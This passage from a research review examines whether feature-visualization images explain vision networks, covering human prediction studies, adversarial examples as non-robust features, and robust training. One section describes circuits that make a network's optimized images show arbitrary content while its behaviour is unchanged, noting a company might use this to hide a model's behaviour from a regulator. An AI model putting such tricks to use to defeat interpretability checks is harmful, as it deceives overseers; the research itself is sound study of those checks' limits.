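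The main comparison with MACO is weaker than it first appears. The published human averages, 1.92 for MACO and 2.92 for the new method, match the scores of only three of the four raters. Including the fourth gives 2.02 and 2.88. One rater scored the two methods almost equally (2.77 and 2.90), while another scored the new method much higher (1.02 and 3.57). The appendix also describes the MACO baseline as optimizing pixels directly and doesn't mention fixed magnitudes, which define the method Fel and colleagues proposed. The comparison still suggests that the search affects how clear the images are, but it may be weak evidence about MACO itself.

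Zhou and colleagues also replaced the ImageNet prior with a diffusion model trained only on faces. The average score on an automatic measure of image quality fell from 0.58 to 0.48, so the prior affected the images. But the face model still scored higher than the baseline, MACO, at 0.42, even when depicting features that respond to wings or tennis balls. Evidently, what the prior contributes can raise the score whether or not it explains the feature.

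In another test they kept a feature's score between about 16 and 18 and added a second score for how well the image matched a caption about a great white shark. As the weight on the caption increased, the images' content changed drastically. A high feature score therefore leaves much of the image undetermined, and in ordinary use the prior determines the rest, as the caption did here.

The picture can also change with the optimization strength alone. For one feature, samples with moderate scores showed green surfaces and line markings like a tennis court's, often without a ball. At higher scores, a tennis ball appeared consistently, while the surroundings varied more. Someone who saw only the highest-scoring images might conclude that the feature detects tennis balls and miss its response to courts. This is a single example, but the images look natural, so even a realistic maximizing image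 can show only part of a concept.

Zhou and colleagues list as limits the method's bias towards natural-looking images and its speed of 96 seconds per image, compared with 48 for the MACO baseline. They also stress that a realistic image is not necessarily interpretable.

### Features inside an image generator

The same techniques can show what parts of an image generator respond to. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) studied one layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a diffusion model that works on a compressed version of the image. They optimized the compressed image to maximize the activation of either one raw channel or one feature that a sparse autoencoder had found in the layer.

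The starting image acted as a strong prior. It was generated while the chosen channel or feature was artificially increased. When the search started from random noise instead, it produced high-frequency noise for every channel and feature tested.

The raw channels gave mostly incoherent images. One channel produced a mix of eyes, noses, paws and feathers, and the training images that activated it most showed dogs, cats and bears. Another produced butterfly shapes at one stage of denoising and noise at others. Many of the autoencoder features gave recognizable images, including human figures, roses and cables. The search pushed both channels and features well above their normal range. The animal channel reached 14.3, compared with 3 to 5 in normal operation, and a feature for diagonal compositions reached 10.6, compared with 3 to 4. Images can therefore stay coherent far above the normal range,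 at least for some features and with a suitable starting image.

The diagonal feature is the most convincing case. Its optimized images consistently showed strokes running from the top left to the bottom right. The dataset images that activated it shared no object or texture, only a diagonal arrangement that was easy to overlook. The pictures generated with the feature turned up showed no consistent diagonal, so the starting image is unlikely to have supplied it. This is less certain for the roses or the human figures, because the starting image was meant to suggest a recognizable object.

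Regularization also changed what one of the features appeared to mean. With weak regularization, the optimized image was a muddy texture resembling a crowd. With stronger random shifts, rotation and scaling, it showed cables instead, which also appeared in the real images that activated the feature most. This match makes it more likely that the cables reflect the feature and not just the regularizer.

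Szokalski and Modrzejewski did not fully control their comparison between channels and features. They tuned the two searches separately, by eye, on a small set of channels and features. For the raw channels, they used a total-variation penalty and smoothed gradients. For the features, they used a penalty that kept the mean and spread of the compressed image near their normal values. The starting images also differed in how strongly the channel or feature had been increased. Some of the difference in clarity may therefore come from these settings, although Zhou and colleagues found a similar advantage for autoencoder features when they used the same sampler for both.

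## Do optimized images describe how the network treats ordinary images?

An optimized image may reveal little about how a unit responds to photographs, even when people can name what the image shows. Researchers have tested this by showing people optimized images for a unit and asking them to predict the unit's response to new photographs.

### Predicting responses to photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how well optimized images help people predict GoogLeNet's responses to photographs. Participants saw nine reference images that strongly activated a channel and nine that activated it very little. They then chose which of two new photographs, taken from opposite ends of the channel's activation range, activated it more. In some trials the reference images were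 photographs, and in others they were optimized using Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert's Fourier-space search.

The ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with optimized images, where guessing would give 50%. With photographs they reached 92%, and their correct answers came about 3.7 seconds sooner. The gap was wider in a second experiment with 23 participants, who scored 72% with optimized images and 91% with photographs. Experience with neural networks made no significant difference. Using channels that the researchers had chosen as especially interpretable didn't help much either.

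Participants who saw no reference images scored close to chance, so the optimized images did contain useful information. But Borowski and colleagues designed the task to be as easy as possible, so 82% is closer to an upper limit than to a typical result. The reference photographs had an advantage because they were the same kind of image as the two photographs in the question, so a participant could match them by general appearance. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want explanations of how networks treat natural images. That is reasonable, but matching photographs correctly doesn't show that someone knows which part of a photograph caused the response.

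Supporters of feature visualization claim an advantage on this point, because an optimized image should leave out features that merely accompany the cause of a response. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this claim with photographs that each strongly activated a GoogLeNet unit. They made two copies of each photograph and covered part of each copy with a plain square of 90 × 90 pixels. They placed the square where it reduced the unit's response most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more.

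Crowd workers were right 67% of the time after seeing optimized images and 60% of the time with no reference images. But they did equally well (66% to 67%) after seeing photographs, a mixture of photographs and optimized images, or photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important spot. Even a rule that ignored the unit and chose the copy with its main object uncovered reached 63%. The two lead researchers took the test and did only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the crowd workers, so lack of effort is unlikely to explain the low scores. However, the square was imprecise because it could cover several features at once, and in some photographs the two positions affected the response by similar amounts, which made the question harder.

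Larger networks are no easier to understand in this way. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the choice between two photographs for units from nine networks, with more than 1,900 participants. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and two had learned from 400 million captioned images. Given reference photographs, people chose correctly about 80% of the time whichever network the unit came from. Optimized images helped less, and they tended to help least for the most accurate networks. The method for optimizing the images had been developed on GoogLeNet, which may partly explain this trend. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the number of steps and the strength of one penalty for each network, but couldn't revisit every other choice.

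Optimized images were significantly more helpful for a robustly trained ResNet-50 (one trained to keep its answers the same under small worst-case changes to the input) than for an ordinary one, but still less helpful than photographs. Even the 80% figure depends on an easy comparison, since accuracy fell sharply when the two photographs activated the unit less extremely.

### Circuits that produce arbitrary visualizations

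In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) showed that a unit's optimized image can be unrelated to how the unit responds to photographs. They built a small circuit that makes a unit respond to one thing in photographs while its optimized image shows another.

Suppose that unit F in a trained network responds to feathers and unit D to doughnuts. The circuit adds a classifier, E, that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for any image that arises during activation maximization. This is an easy distinction, because the search starts from noise and never passes through anything like a photograph, and the classifier was right 99.5% of the time. Three more units combine the signals:

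B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F + kE − k)

A = B + C

Here k is a constant larger than any response of D or F. Suppose k is 100 and a photograph of a feather gives F = 20 and D = 3. E is 1 for a photograph, so B is max(0, 3 − 100) = 0 and C is max(0, 20 + 100 − 100) = 20. A is therefore 20, the same as F. During a search E is 0, so C is 0 and A equals D. Gradient ascent on A then follows the gradient of D, the doughnut unit, and produces a doughnut, even though D has no effect on A for photographs.

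Geirhos and colleagues added a copy of the circuit for every unit in GoogLeNet's last layer, so that the search for each class unit produced another class's image. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. On photographs of objects outside the ImageNet classes, its answers matched the original network's 98.6% of the time. They also replaced unit D with one whose weights contained a copy of the Mona Lisa, and the search then produced a distorted Mona Lisa.

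Their other method needs no classifier. It relies on the fact that optimized images usually activate a unit far more strongly than any photograph does. They added a term to each unit's response that stays at zero over the range that photographs produce and grows quickly above it. The modified and original units are like the two height scores that agree on almost all adults and differ only above 200 cm. With this method, all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 gave nearly the same optimized image, and the network's accuracy didn't change.

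Someone has to build these circuits deliberately. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that this may rarely happen, although a company might do it to hide a model's behaviour from a regulator who relied on feature visualization. The circuits prove that correct behaviour on photographs places almost no constraint on the optimized image, but they don't show whether ordinary training separates the two in a similar way.

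### Activity inside an unmodified network

Geirhos and colleagues compared the activity that optimized images and photographs cause in an ordinary GoogLeNet. They chose ten classes at random and made ten optimized images for each class unit. If an optimized image for "cat" contains the features the network uses to recognize cats, it should activate many of the same units as photographs of cats, in earlier layers as well as the last.

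They measured how similar two images were at a given layer by ranking each image's activations and correlating the ranks. They then rescaled the result so that 1 was the average similarity between photographs of the same class and 0 was the average between photographs of different classes. Over roughly the first two thirds of the network, the similarity between optimized images and photographs of the same class was close to 0, so an optimized image of a cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of pizza is. The similarity rose only in the last third.

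The low similarity continued into middle layers, where shared features such as paws ought to appear. A difference only in the earliest layers would matter little, since an informative picture can have different colours and edges from a photograph. Unfamiliarity alone doesn't seem to explain the low similarity. Geirhos and colleagues repeated the comparison with NINCO, a set of photographs of objects that are not among the ImageNet classes. Except in the last few layers, two NINCO photographs of the same kind of object still caused much more similar activity than an optimized image and a photograph did. However, optimized images may be further from the training photographs than anything in NINCO.

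The evidence from Geirhos and colleagues shows that optimized images cause very different activity from photographs until late in the network. This is narrower than their conclusion that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images. The evidence comes from one network, one search method and ten class units. Their similarity measure also treats the same feature at two positions as two separate activations, which could lower the similarity for an image that repeats a motif throughout. People in the prediction tests also learned something from optimized images, though they learned more from photographs.

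An image can also pass this check and still mislead. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds only to grass in a network trained on photographs of cows in fields. A realistic optimized image of a cow on grass would cause the same activity as those photographs, but it wouldn't show that the cow was irrelevant to the unit. Methods that rely on a strong image prior, or that match the activity that photographs cause, may do well on the check for this reason.

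### Inferring a function from its maximum

A better search or prior might produce images that pass the comparison. Geirhos and colleagues also prove a limit on what anyone can infer from a unit's maximum, even with a perfect search.

Two hypothetical units illustrate the problem. Both respond to the fraction of a dog's face that is visible in a picture. The first unit's response stays at zero until half the face is visible, then rises steadily. The second unit's response rises steadily until half the face is visible, then stays at its maximum.

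| Fraction of face visible | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First unit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Second unit | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A picture with no face gives both units their lowest response, 0, and a picture with a whole face gives both their highest, 1. The same pair of images could therefore represent either unit. Yet a half-visible face has no effect on the first and activates the second fully. (Each unit has a flat stretch at one end, so other pictures tie with the extreme one, but a very slight slope would break the ties and change almost nothing else.)

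Suppose someone has the minimizing and maximizing images, knows both scores exactly, and uses any rule to predict the response to other inputs. The rule must give a single number for a half-visible face, but the true response could be 0 or 1 depending on the unit, so the prediction will be wrong by at least 0.5 for one of the two units. Always guessing halfway between the two scores, without looking at the images, guarantees an error of at most 0.5.

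Geirhos and colleagues prove that the same difficulty arises for any pair of images and scores, unless the function is constant. It arises even if we know that the function is a neural network, a network trained to minimize its prediction error, a function made of straight pieces, or one that only rises or only falls. In all these cases, no rule can reliably predict even whether a response will be nearer the maximum or the minimum. If the function is convex (curving upward everywhere), no rule can guarantee an error below a quarter of the range.

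Two linear scores can also reach their maximum at the same image and their minimum at the same image. Suppose an image has two pixels, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. The functions x₁ and 1 − x₂ both equal 0 at (0, 1) and 1 at (1, 0), but at (1, 1) the first equals 1 and the second equals 0. The limits on pixel values cause this ambiguity, because the search pushes a pixel to its limit whether that pixel affects the score a little or a lot. Geirhos and colleagues note that regularization may remove the ambiguity for linear functions. An L2 penalty, for example, does so by making the best image a copy of the weights.

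The positive results cover very simple functions, namely constants and straight lines with a single input. Knowing a limit on how steeply the function can change may also help. Each unit in the dog example has a maximum slope of 2. If we knew the slope could never exceed 1, only a straight line would fit the two extremes, and a half-visible face would have to score 0.5.

The theorem is about the worst case. For every function a rule predicts well, the same class contains another that the rule predicts badly, but the theorem doesn't show which kind ordinary training tends to produce. An accuracy of 82% in the prediction test is therefore consistent with the theorem. Geirhos and colleagues leave the typical case as an open problem, and argue that their counterexamples are simple enough for a network to learn. The theorem also applies to explanations that use a unit's top-scoring photographs,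 so it can't explain why photographs helped people more than optimized images did.

### Forming hypotheses and adding structure

Geirhos and colleagues recommend feature visualization for exploring what a network might have learned, but not for confirming it. For example, the arms in the dumbbell images suggested that the network associates arms with dumbbells, which one could test by comparing its scores for photographs of dumbbells with and without an arm. A wrong hypothesis does little harm if someone tests it, but people may mistake a clear picture for an answer. Maximizing the score also never suggests hypotheses about features that matter only at moderate scores.

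They also advise combining optimized images with other methods and with photographs that strongly activate the unit. Other researchers have shown how to manipulate those photographs too, and the top-scoring sentences for a unit in a language model can mislead in much the same way.

Geirhos and colleagues suggest a more lasting solution: build networks with more structure, for example by making units more linear, so that a maximum reveals more about the rest of the function. As a first test, they took 84 GoogLeNet units for which the 2023 study had measured how well people could predict the responses. They started gradient ascent from strongly activating photographs and measured how far the gradient turned from one step to the next. People predicted units more accurately when the gradient turned less at the start, with a correlation of −0.36 between turning and accuracy. The relationship weakened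 over the full search, and another measure, the distance between the search path and a straight line, showed no relationship to accuracy. They describe the evidence as preliminary.

Robust training adds a different kind of structure by limiting how quickly a score can change. This fits the finding that optimized images helped people more with the robust ResNet-50. But robust training doesn't prevent deliberate manipulation. The method that uses extra terms also worked on a robustly trained ResNet-50, and lowered its accuracy by only 0.14 percentage points.

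### Spurious features in concept vectors

Optimized images have been more successful at revealing mistakes in concept vectors. A concept vector is a direction in a layer's activations that researchers fit to labelled examples of a concept such as "car". An image's score is how far its activations lie along that direction. If most of the cars in the examples are on roads, the vector may partly represent roads.

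Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, fitted vectors for 148 kinds of object in a ResNet50. The usual method is to train a linear classifier to separate photographs with the object from photographs without it. To test how much such a vector depends on things that accompany the object, they trained a second vector on photographs that did not contain the object but that the first vector had mistaken for it. The second vector still classified photographs with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the first. High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a vector represents the intended concept.

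The optimized images for the ordinary "car" vector and the deliberately wrong vector both contained vegetation and stretches of road. These features became much less prominent when Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues removed the component that the two vectors shared. They also fitted vectors to the outlines of objects, so that a vector had to respond where the object was. The optimized images for these vectors contained less background, with less water in the boat images and less grass in the horse images.

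Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues ran two numerical tests, which supported what the images suggested. In one, they replaced the background of each test photograph with a random image that didn't contain the object. In the other, they calculated how much of the positive evidence for the object came from inside its outline. The pooled vectors in the table treat a feature the same way wherever it appears in the image.

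| Vector | Accuracy, original backgrounds | Accuracy, random backgrounds | Positive evidence inside the outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 82.9% | 55.1% | 16.1% |
| Classifier, pooled | 84.8% | 57.1% | 18.6% |
| Outline | 63.3% | 59.0% | 23.1% |
| Outline, pooled | 72.8% | 60.7% | 22.5% |

With random backgrounds, the classifier vectors did little better than guessing. Pasting an object onto a new background makes a photograph unnatural, which may explain part of the drop in accuracy, but the outline vectors lost much less accuracy on the same photographs. Both the images and the measurements therefore indicate that the classifier vectors depended more on the background than the outline vectors did.

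The optimized images missed some properties of the vectors. Pooling improved both measures for the classifier vectors but hardly changed their optimized images. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues mapped which positions contributed to the score and found that many vectors for buildings relied on the upper corners of the photograph, perhaps because sky there indicates an outdoor scene. They report that this reliance was hard to detect with other visualization methods.

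They also found optimized images more useful than strongly activating photographs for noticing spurious features, although photographs had been more useful in the prediction tests. Both findings can be true because most photographs of cars include a road, so a road in a top-scoring photograph attracts no attention. A search that starts from noise is unlikely to add a road unless the road raises the score. But the researchers judged the images themselves and knew which concept each vector was supposed to represent, so people without that knowledge might not notice the same spurious features.

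## Are the strange patterns real regularities that people do not use?

The fine static in an unconstrained image might have the same kind of explanation as the road in the optimized images of cars. Photographs of each class may contain faint patterns that people overlook but that predict the label, and training for accuracy rewards a classifier for using them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued for this explanation using adversarial examples, which are ordinary images changed slightly so that a network misclassifies them.

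### Useful and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the data. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

E[y f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

E means the average over the data. A feature is robustly useful if it still tends to match the label after an adversary has changed every input in the most damaging way allowed:

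E[min over δ in Δ of y f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

Here δ is the change and Δ is the set of allowed changes, such as all changes of at most 0.04 to each pixel value. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition, but its average in the second condition is negative.

Suppose we want to tell dogs (y = 1) from cats (y = −1). One visible cue, ear shape, has the value 1 or −1 and matches the label 90% of the time. Each image also has 10,000 pixel values, which vary independently with a standard deviation of 1 around a mean of 0.02 for dogs and −0.02 for cats. A single pixel value is almost useless. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign matches the label 97.7% of the time.

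If an adversary can move each value by up to 0.04, the usefulness of ear shape falls only from 0.80 to 0.76. But the pixel average in a picture of a dog drops from about 0.02 to about −0.02, so its usefulness goes from 0.89 to −0.89 and its sign is wrong 97.7% of the time. The adversary can therefore reverse the pixel average, even though it is a better predictor than ear shape on ordinary images. The linear unit in the fooling-image example was just as easy to exploit, but its weights had random signs, so it carried no information about any class.

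### Training on images that look mislabelled

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether the changes that fool a network contain useful features. They trained an ordinary classifier. For each training photograph, they picked a target class, changed the photograph slightly until the classifier assigned it to that class, and relabelled it with the target class. For CIFAR-10, they limited each change to the equivalent of shifting every colour value in the photograph by about two of its 256 brightness levels.

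They trained a new network from scratch on these altered images and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels. In one version of the experiment they picked the target classes at random, and in the other they used a fixed rule that gave every dog, for example, the same wrong label. The table gives the accuracy on unaltered photographs for CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

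| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target classes | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, target classes set by a rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

To a person, the new training sets look almost entirely mislabelled. With random targets, the visible content of an image has nothing to do with its label, so a network that relied on it should get about 10% on CIFAR-10, the same as guessing. With a fixed rule, a network that relied on visible content should do worse than guessing. If it learned to call everything dog-shaped a horse, for example, it would get nearly every photograph of a dog wrong.

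The high accuracies make sense if the changes contained useful features. In the dog and cat example, an altered dog labelled "cat" still has a dog's ears, but its pixel average is now negative, which is typical of a cat. A new network can learn from such images to associate a negative pixel average with cats, and this association also holds in real photographs. If the changes had only exploited an accidental flaw in the first classifier, the new network would have learned a pattern that doesn't help with real photographs.

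Shared features would also explain why adversarial examples made for one network often fool another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on altered images made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned the most from these images.

The result has held up in later experiments. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracies of 62.0% and 33.4% for the two versions on CIFAR-10. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) repeated the random version on five sets of small medical images and found accuracy well above chance on all of them. For example, the new network reached 59% on tissue slides (chance is 11%) and 82% on chest X-rays for pneumonia (chance is 50%).

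### Other explanations of the experiment

The online journal Distill published six comments on the experiment, and the original researchers answered them in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019). One concern was that the altered images might contain faint traces of ordinary, visible features. Suppose a robust feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the adversary can move it by 0.1. With random targets, the feature starts out unrelated to the new label, but the adversary always moves it towards that label, which creates a correlation of about 0.1 that a network might learn from.

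Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this effect with a linear classifier that could use only ten robust features. Trained on the random-target images, it scored 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test photographs, so visible features explain part of the 63.3%. (Goh compares his result with 88%, but that figure is for Restricted ImageNet.) When a rule set the target classes, the same test gave 6.8%, which is below chance, because the robust features still point strongly to the wrong class after the adversary has changed them. The 43.7% result is therefore better evidence for non-robust features than the 63.3% result, even though it is lower.

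Another objection is that the definition of a useful, non-robust feature includes features whose non-robust part is useless. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) gives an example that combines a useful, robust feature with a useless, non-robust one. The dog detector with added static from the fooling-image discussion is another. It predicts labels well and a small change can reverse it, so it meets the definition, although the static has no connection with dogs. Engstrom and colleagues accept that their definition allows such cases, but reply that these cases can't explain the experiment's result. An adversary would change only the static, so a new network trained on the relabelled images would associate real dog features with the wrong class and do badly on photographs.

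Eric Wallace suggested in his comment that the new network was recovering what the first one had learned, a process known as distillation. Engstrom and colleagues agree in a sense, but point out that the experiment also works when the two networks have different designs, so the new one cannot simply be copying weights. If it is copying features, those features must work on real photographs. In another comment, Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer reported that networks can learn to classify images from their high-frequency components alone. This supports the idea that fine texture, which dominates many unconstrained images, contains real information about the class.

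### Adversarial examples without useful features

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) shows that a search can also fool a network without using features that other networks share. Nakkiran trained ten extra networks on the same task. At each step, his search pushed the image towards the wrong class for the network under attack while keeping it in the correct class for the other ten. He then trained a new network on the altered images, with each label shifted to the next class. The table compares his method with the standard search when each value in the image can change by at most eight brightness levels.

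| Result | Standard search | Nakkiran's search |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the attacked network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Fools a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| New network's accuracy on correct labels | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| New network's accuracy on shifted labels | 40.4% | 75.9% |

The network trained on Nakkiran's images mostly learned to recognize the visible object and give it the shifted label, as a person would have. The changes to the images did almost nothing to help it classify real photographs correctly.

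Nakkiran also produced adversarial examples for a task with no obvious non-robust features. The images were all black or all white with a little noise, and 10% had the wrong label. A simple rule could separate them even after changes of 0.9 per pixel, on a scale where black is −1 and white is 1. But when he trained a ResNet18 until it fitted nearly all of the 10,000 training labels, including the wrong ones, changes of 0.01 per pixel could reverse its answer on almost every test image. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust.

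Engstrom and colleagues reply that fixing bugs will not make a network robust as long as it also relies on useful features that a small change can reverse. They say they never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They add that Nakkiran's examples strengthen the evidence for a link between transfer and useful features, because making the changes specific to one network also made them useless for learning.

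Crawford and colleagues estimated how common each kind is. They tested each adversarial example on four other networks that differed from the target only in their random starting weights. If the change hardly affected these networks, it probably exploited a bug in the target. For an ordinary ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, about 40% of successful attacks met their loosest criterion for a bug when each value could change by up to three brightness levels. This fell to 15% at five levels and 0.2% at eight. Small changes therefore often exploit bugs, while larger ones mostly use features that the networks share.

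They also applied random cropping, flipping, rotation and colour changes to the images. After these changes, ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label 95% of the time, while those made by Nakkiran's method returned to the correct label 86% of the time. The random transformations in feature visualization may therefore remove many bugs but leave many non-robust features. The dotted images made for OpenCLIP look more like bugs than the pattern-encoded images of 2014 do, judging by how well they transferred. This comparison is only suggestive, because the searches that produced these images had no limit on how far they could change them.

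A more recent proposal is that bugs and features have a common source. A network can represent more concepts than it has units by giving them overlapping directions in its activations, which researchers call superposition. Each overlap is small, but an adversary can use many at once. If 50 unrelated concepts each overlap with "dog" by 0.1, activating all of them by 0.1 raises the activation for "dog" by 0.5. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that adversarial images look like noise because they combine traces of many such concepts. The traces could still help a new network learn, because each comes from something useful. However, this seems to require separately trained networks to have similar overlaps.

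In toy networks with 100 features and 20 units, Gorton and Lewis found that more superposition generally made a network easier to attack, and that training it to resist attacks reduced superposition. They couldn't control superposition in a real network, but in ResNet18, sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activity of more robust versions more accurately, which is indirect evidence that those versions had less superposition.

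### Usefulness under other kinds of training

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue that a real feature should be useful for more than predicting labels. They created images containing either robust or non-robust features, using another method from Ilyas and colleagues. This method adjusts an unrelated starting image until a network's last-layer activity matches its activity for a chosen photograph. If the network is an ordinary classifier, the resulting image contains the features the classifier uses, most of which people cannot see.

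Li and colleagues then trained networks on these images in four ways: ordinary training with labels, contrastive learning (matching altered copies of the same image), filling in hidden parts of an image, and removing noise as a diffusion model does. To compare the networks, they trained a linear classifier on what each had learned and divided its accuracy by the accuracy obtained from ordinary photographs.

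On CIFAR-10, the worst ratio across the four kinds of training was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, a larger set of small photographs, the ratio for non-robust features was 0.65 for training with labels but only 0.14 for the diffusion model, while the ratios for robust features were 0.88 and 0.86. Adversarial examples transferred well between models of different designs trained with labels, but poorly between models trained in different ways, even when they shared a design. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one kind of training.

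The findings are compatible with those of Ilyas and colleagues, because the two groups mean different things by a real feature. In the dogs and cats example, the class difference accounts for only 0.04% of the variation in each pixel value. A network that fills in missing pixels would gain almost nothing by representing this difference, yet the difference predicts the label 97.7% of the time. A pattern can therefore be a real regularity in the photographs but useful only for predicting labels. The experiments still show that non-robust features contain much less of the general information about images that helps with other tasks.

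### Robust training

The relabelling experiment used ordinary classifiers throughout. To see how much the network matters, we can keep the search the same and apply it to a network trained to ignore non-robust features. Ordinary training adjusts the weights θ to make the average loss L (a measure of error) as small as possible. Robust training, also called adversarial training, minimizes the loss under the worst allowed change:

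min over θ of E[max over δ in Δ of L(x + δ, y; θ)]

In practice, the computer holds the weights fixed and takes several gradient steps on each training image to find a small change that raises the loss as much as possible. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images, and repeats the process with new changes.

In the dogs and cats example, an ordinary classifier that combined ear shape with the pixel average could reach 98.8% accuracy. If the adversary can move every value by 0.04, relying on the pixel average lowers accuracy, because the adversary can reverse it. A robust classifier would learn to use only the ears and would be right 90% of the time, with or without the adversary.

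Real networks show a similar trade-off. Crawford and colleagues found that robust training on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs from 94.1% to 87.8%, but raised it from 0.7% to 61.6% on photographs altered by up to eight brightness levels. Some of the loss of accuracy may be avoidable. *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025) attributes part of it to the difficulty of learning certain features during robust training. Ilyas and colleagues also describe a simple task on which a classifier could be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, but ordinary training finds an accurate classifier that isn't robust.

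### Optimized images from robust networks

With a robust network, a plain gradient search often produces something people can recognize. Li and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted the image to match a network's last-layer activity for a photograph. The results looked like noise for ordinary networks, but showed content related to the photograph for robustly trained ones. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar contrast between ordinary and robust versions of CLIP. It also notes that earlier researchers had generated meaningful images by maximizing the probability of a class on robust classifiers.

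Ilyas and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation, based on two classes whose inputs follow bell curves. Suppose the inputs have two independent coordinates. In the first, the class averages are 1 and −1 and the standard deviation is 1. In the second, the averages are 0.1 and −0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.1. Both coordinates predict the class equally well, but a person would notice only the first. The gradient of the classifier's score in each coordinate is proportional to the class average divided by the variance:

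1 / 1 = 1 and 0.1 / 0.01 = 10

Gradient ascent therefore changes the faint coordinate ten times as fast as the visible one. Robust training makes the classifier behave as if both variances were larger. With a moderately strong adversary (λ = 4 in their formula), the variances become about 1.46 and 0.31, and the gradient becomes

1 / 1.46 ≈ 0.69 and 0.1 / 0.31 ≈ 0.33

The search now changes mainly the visible coordinate, without a generator or a penalty for unnatural images. Gradient ascent therefore does not always produce static, and in these cases much of the static comes from what the ordinary network learned.

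A clear image from a robust network doesn't explain an ordinary network, because the two networks use different features. Ilyas and colleagues argue that no explanation of a network can be both faithful and meaningful to people as long as the network relies on non-robust features.

### Correcting the concept or adding a human preference

Ilyas and colleagues describe robust training as a prior on which features the network may use. People choose this prior when they decide which changes to the images to allow. On this view, the patterns that robust training suppresses do predict the labels, so suppressing them doesn't correct a mistake about the data. Robustly trained networks are less accurate on ordinary photographs, which supports this view.

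The medical experiments strengthen the case for correction. Mouton and colleagues also tested their networks on images damaged in ways no adversary had designed, such as by noise, blurring or compression. The table gives accuracy averaged over the classes.

| Images | Ordinary training | Robust training |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, original | 88.6% | 76.1% |
| Tissue slides, damaged | 24.9% | 45.8% |
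| Retinal scans, original | 82.9% | 72.6% |
| Retinal scans, damaged | 27.7% | 60.9% |

Robust training helped with damaged images on four of the five datasets, but not on pneumonia X-rays. The damage was artificial, and training on damaged images might have closed part of the gap. Still, many of the patterns that raised accuracy on the original images seem to depend on how clean those images were, which a doctor would not consider part of the disease. Croce and colleagues also found that robust versions of CLIP matched human judgements of which images look alike more often. For one version, the match rate rose from 85.1% to 91.1%, although it was not trained on any such judgements.

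The preference seems to depend on the training procedure as well as the data. Ilyas and colleagues used a robust network to make training images that contained mainly robust features, and found that ordinary training on these images produced a fairly robust classifier. Li and colleagues found much less robustness under stronger attacks. Crawford and colleagues measured 42.2% accuracy when brightness changed by three levels and 2.0% when it changed by eight, compared with 83.2% and 61.6% for a robustly trained network. They found that the network given ordinary training had gone back to using non-robust features, apparently because robust features contain non-robust ones that ordinary training can pick out.

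Whether robust training corrects a concept depends on what the concept is supposed to cover. A faint pattern may be good evidence that a photograph shows a dog, but changing the pattern doesn't turn the dog into a cat. A classifier that changes its answer is therefore wrong about the altered image, even though the pattern is a real regularity in photographs. Maximization makes this problem worse. If a search raised every pixel value in the dogs and cats example to 1, the pixel average would be 50 times its usual value for a dog, and we couldn't use photographs to check whether an average that high still indicated a dog.

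Robust training corrects only mistakes that the allowed changes can expose. The robust network of Crawford and colleagues fell to 14.2% accuracy when changes of 16 brightness levels were allowed, and to 1.4% at 32. An unconstrained search goes much further, so robust training often produces a recognizable result but doesn't guarantee one. Robust training would probably also leave the arms on the dumbbells, because a change of a few brightness levels can't erase an arm.

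## What do maximizing images look like for brains?

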